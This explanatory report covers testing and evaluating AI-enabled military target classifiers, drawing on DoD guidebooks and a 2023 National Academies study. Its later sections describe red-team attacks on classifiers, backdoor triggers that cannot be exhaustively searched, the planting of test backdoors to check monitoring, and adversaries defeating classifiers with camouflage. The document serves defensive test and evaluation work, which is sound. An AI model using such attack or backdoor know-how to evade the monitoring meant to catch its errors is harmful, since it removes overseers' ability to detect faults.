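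Experimental design reduces the total number of trials by choosing which combinations of conditions to test. In pairwise testing, every pair of conditions, such as fog and long range, appears together at least once. Here that requires 20 combinations and 440 trials. Pairwise testing can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as fog, long range and a shallow angle. Covering every group of three requires 60 combinations and 1,320 trials. The Department of Defense's testing manual includes combinatorial methods like these among its examples of current techniques.

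A statistical model can then estimate performance in the combinations that nobody tested. A common choice is logistic regression, where $p$ is the probability of success and each $\beta$ is a number that the model estimates from the trials:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_{\text{weather}}+\beta_{\text{angle}}+\beta_{\text{range}}+\beta_{\text{mode}}$$

This model has 11 numbers to estimate instead of 120 separate success rates, so each trial helps to estimate performance in many combinations of conditions. This reduction depends on assuming that each condition has the same effect on the odds of success whatever the other conditions are.

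Suppose a detector finds 95% of vehicles in clear air at short range, 90% in fog at short range, and 90% in clear air at long range. The odds of success are 19 to 1 in the first case and 9 to 1 in the other two, so fog and distance each multiply the odds by 9/19. For fog and long range together, the model predicts odds of 4.3 to 1, or a success rate of 81%. The true rate might be 40%, because a distant vehicle covers few pixels and fog removes the contrast from those. The model can include a term for each pair of conditions, but it then has 46 numbers to estimate, too many to determine from the results of 20 combinations.

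According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), standard experimental designs assume that performance changes smoothly between tested points. They therefore tend to overestimate how predictable a machine learning system is, and can miss its worst failures. Aircraft testers know from physics that behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound, so they can test that region more closely. No comparable theory predicts where a classifier will fail. For example, the infrared detector trained on US Army video did worse at 3 kilometres than a smooth curve through its results at shorter ranges would have predicted.

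The guidebook's remedy is to space test points more closely and over a wider range, and to search for the worst cases separately from measuring the average. Both add trials, offsetting some of those saved by experimental design.

### When targets are rare

A test also has to measure false alarms precisely enough for the mix of vehicles the system will encounter. Suppose the system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are targets.

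| | Good weather | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 90% | 60% |
| False alarm rate, per non-target | 1% | 5% |
| Targets reported | 45 | 30 |
| Targets missed | 5 | 20 |
| False reports | About 100 | About 500 |
| Share of reports that are real | 31% | 6% |
| Same share if half of all vehicles were targets | 99% | 92% |

In bad weather, analysts have to check more than three times as many reports and find fewer targets among them. The last row shows how a test can hide this. Testers often use similar numbers of targets and non-targets, because targets are what they want to study. Precision, the share of reports that are real, then looks excellent in both kinds of weather. If $\pi$ is the share of vehicles that are targets, $d$ the detection probability and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

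$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Testers can measure $d$ and $f$ on a balanced set, then use this formula to calculate precision for a realistic value of $\pi$.

Non-targets can therefore determine the size of the test. For nine out of ten reports to be real in good weather, the system could raise only five false alarms among the 9,950 other vehicles, a rate of about 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, the system would have to classify about 6,000 independent non-targets without a false alarm. These should include the buses, tractors and lorries it is most likely to mistake for targets.

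### What the National Academies found in 2023

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study that the US Air Force requested, found that the service relied largely on improvised methods to test AI and had no standard, repeatable process. The Pentagon's operational test office had not yet published formal guidance on AI. The committee considered the Air Force no further behind than most other government organisations.

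An official from the test office told the committee that the office's established test designs were not sufficient for AI, and asked, "How much testing is enough?" The committee expected the answer for updates to existing models to depend on how much had changed. It recommended that any system whose output could lead to lethal action undergo operational testing before each substantial update entered service. To save time, this testing could take place in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the real system.

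Deciding what to test against was part of the difficulty. The National Academies noted that field data contains sensor noise, dropouts and errors from faulty equipment, and that theory does not yet explain well how models behave on such data. On Project Maven, one contractor had cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours, but the National Academies committee found that such tools mostly measured the accuracy of image models in isolation, not the performance of a complete system.

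The Pentagon has since filled the gap in formal guidance. Its manual took effect in December 2024, the guidebook followed in February 2025, and the Department of Defense (2025) added another guidebook for autonomous systems that September. The manual tells testers to define what counts as an adequate test, for example by measuring how similar the test data is to the training data and to the real environment. If test images are too similar to the training images, testers learn little about how the model handles new conditions, but if they are too different, the model may fail without testers learning much about why. The February guidebook describes measures of similarity between datasets as a current research topic, so the official's question still has no general answer.

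The 2025 cuts to the test office left fewer people to apply the guidance. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office had 45 civilian posts by September 2025, down from 126 before the cuts, and by February 2026 it oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route. The Government Accountability Office, which audited the cuts, warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults but did not identify a case of this happening.

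In a separate review, GAO made 13 recommendations to modernise weapons testing, including repeated rounds of testing, digital twins and continuing user feedback. The department fully agreed with seven of them.

### Simulation

A simulator can run all 35,880 trials overnight and create dangerous conditions safely. However, the reliability calculated from those trials applies only to the simulator. More trials reduce the random error but not the difference between simulated and real images.

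According to the guidebook, simulation in early 2025 was not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions. Even simulators that the department had validated for conventional weapons would probably need to be validated again, because a classifier may react to details, such as the texture of grass, that made no difference to older systems.

Simulation is more useful for deciding which combinations to test in real trials. A team could run 1,000 simulated trials in each of the 120 combinations, then take the 20 with the most failures to a test range. It should also test a few of the others, chosen at random, because the simulator may have missed a weakness. If the real failure rates in those are much higher than the simulated ones, the team can't rely on the simulator's ranking.

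### Testing by an opposing team

An opposing team, usually called a red team, tries to make the system fail. It uses the result of each attempt to choose the next one, so it can find faults that lie between the conditions tested in a planned experiment. For example, the Army's error-correcting codes appeared robust under a standard attack, but a skilled team then broke them.

A red team's results do not give a classifier's failure rate. If the red team deceives the classifier in eight of ten attempts, the classifier has serious weaknesses, but it may fail much less often on ordinary missions. If all ten attempts fail, the team may have lacked skill, time or access to the model.

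The National Academies concluded that nobody can test every mark that might trigger a backdoor. A 10-by-10 patch of black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{30}$. Their committee suggested that testers instead plant a backdoor themselves and check whether the system's monitoring software detects the resulting errors.

It also recommended a permanent Air Force red-teaming effort for AI. In March 2026, Peck reported that the Defense Innovation Unit wanted its planned test system to launch attacks automatically. Automation would let testers repeat known attacks on every new model, but people would still have to devise new attacks.

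### Monitoring after fielding

Some changes appear only once a classifier is in use. Examples in the 2023 study include dirt building up on a sensor, a landscape changing gradually, and a software update that alters a sensor's images. Monitoring software can detect darker images or lower confidence scores, but to measure accuracy, staff have to determine the correct answer for a sample of cases.

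Detecting a decline in performance can be slow. Suppose a detector's success rate falls from 90% to 80%, and staff can confirm the locations of ten real targets a week by other means. They would need about 70 targets, or seven weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline with a 5% risk of a false warning. A sudden drop to 30% would be obvious within a week or two.

Recording the right data is also difficult. Some developers of self-driving cars save the moments when the software's choice differs from the driver's, which reduces the amount of data to review. The National Academies pointed out that such commercial systems usually depend on a fast, constant connection, which units at the front often lack. Those units may need equipment and trained staff to retrain and retest models on site.

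Monitoring may also reveal a fault only after the system has made a mistake in real use. The guidebook therefore recommends introducing a system in stages, starting with a limited release, and setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention. A classifier could begin by making suggestions that analysts check against other sources, and be given a larger role only after it has built up a track record in local conditions.

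### Why no finite test covers an opponent who adapts

The calculations above assume that the test conditions resemble those in the field. The test estimates average reliability across the conditions tested, but an opponent who can choose the conditions will push performance towards the worst case.

Suppose a classifier recognises every vehicle except those under one pattern of camouflage net, and one vehicle in 1,000 carries that net. A test of 299 randomly chosen vehicles has a 74% chance of including none with that net. The team would then report at least 99% reliability, which would be correct for that mix of vehicles. If the opponent discovers the weakness and puts the net on every vehicle, the same classifier's reliability falls to zero.

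The team can add that net to the next test, but the opponent can then design another. Testing cannot cover every possible deception, because there is no limit to their number and some are invented only after the test. Mathematical proofs can sometimes cover more than trials by establishing a limit on a model's worst error over an infinite set of inputs, such as all pixel changes below a certain size. But a proof applies only to the set of inputs it defines, and a new decoy or net is not a small change to the pixels.

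A test report can still give the classifier's reliability against particular decoys, nets and jammers on a particular date. Commanders should stop relying on that figure when captured equipment or a rise in missed targets suggests that the opponent has changed methods.
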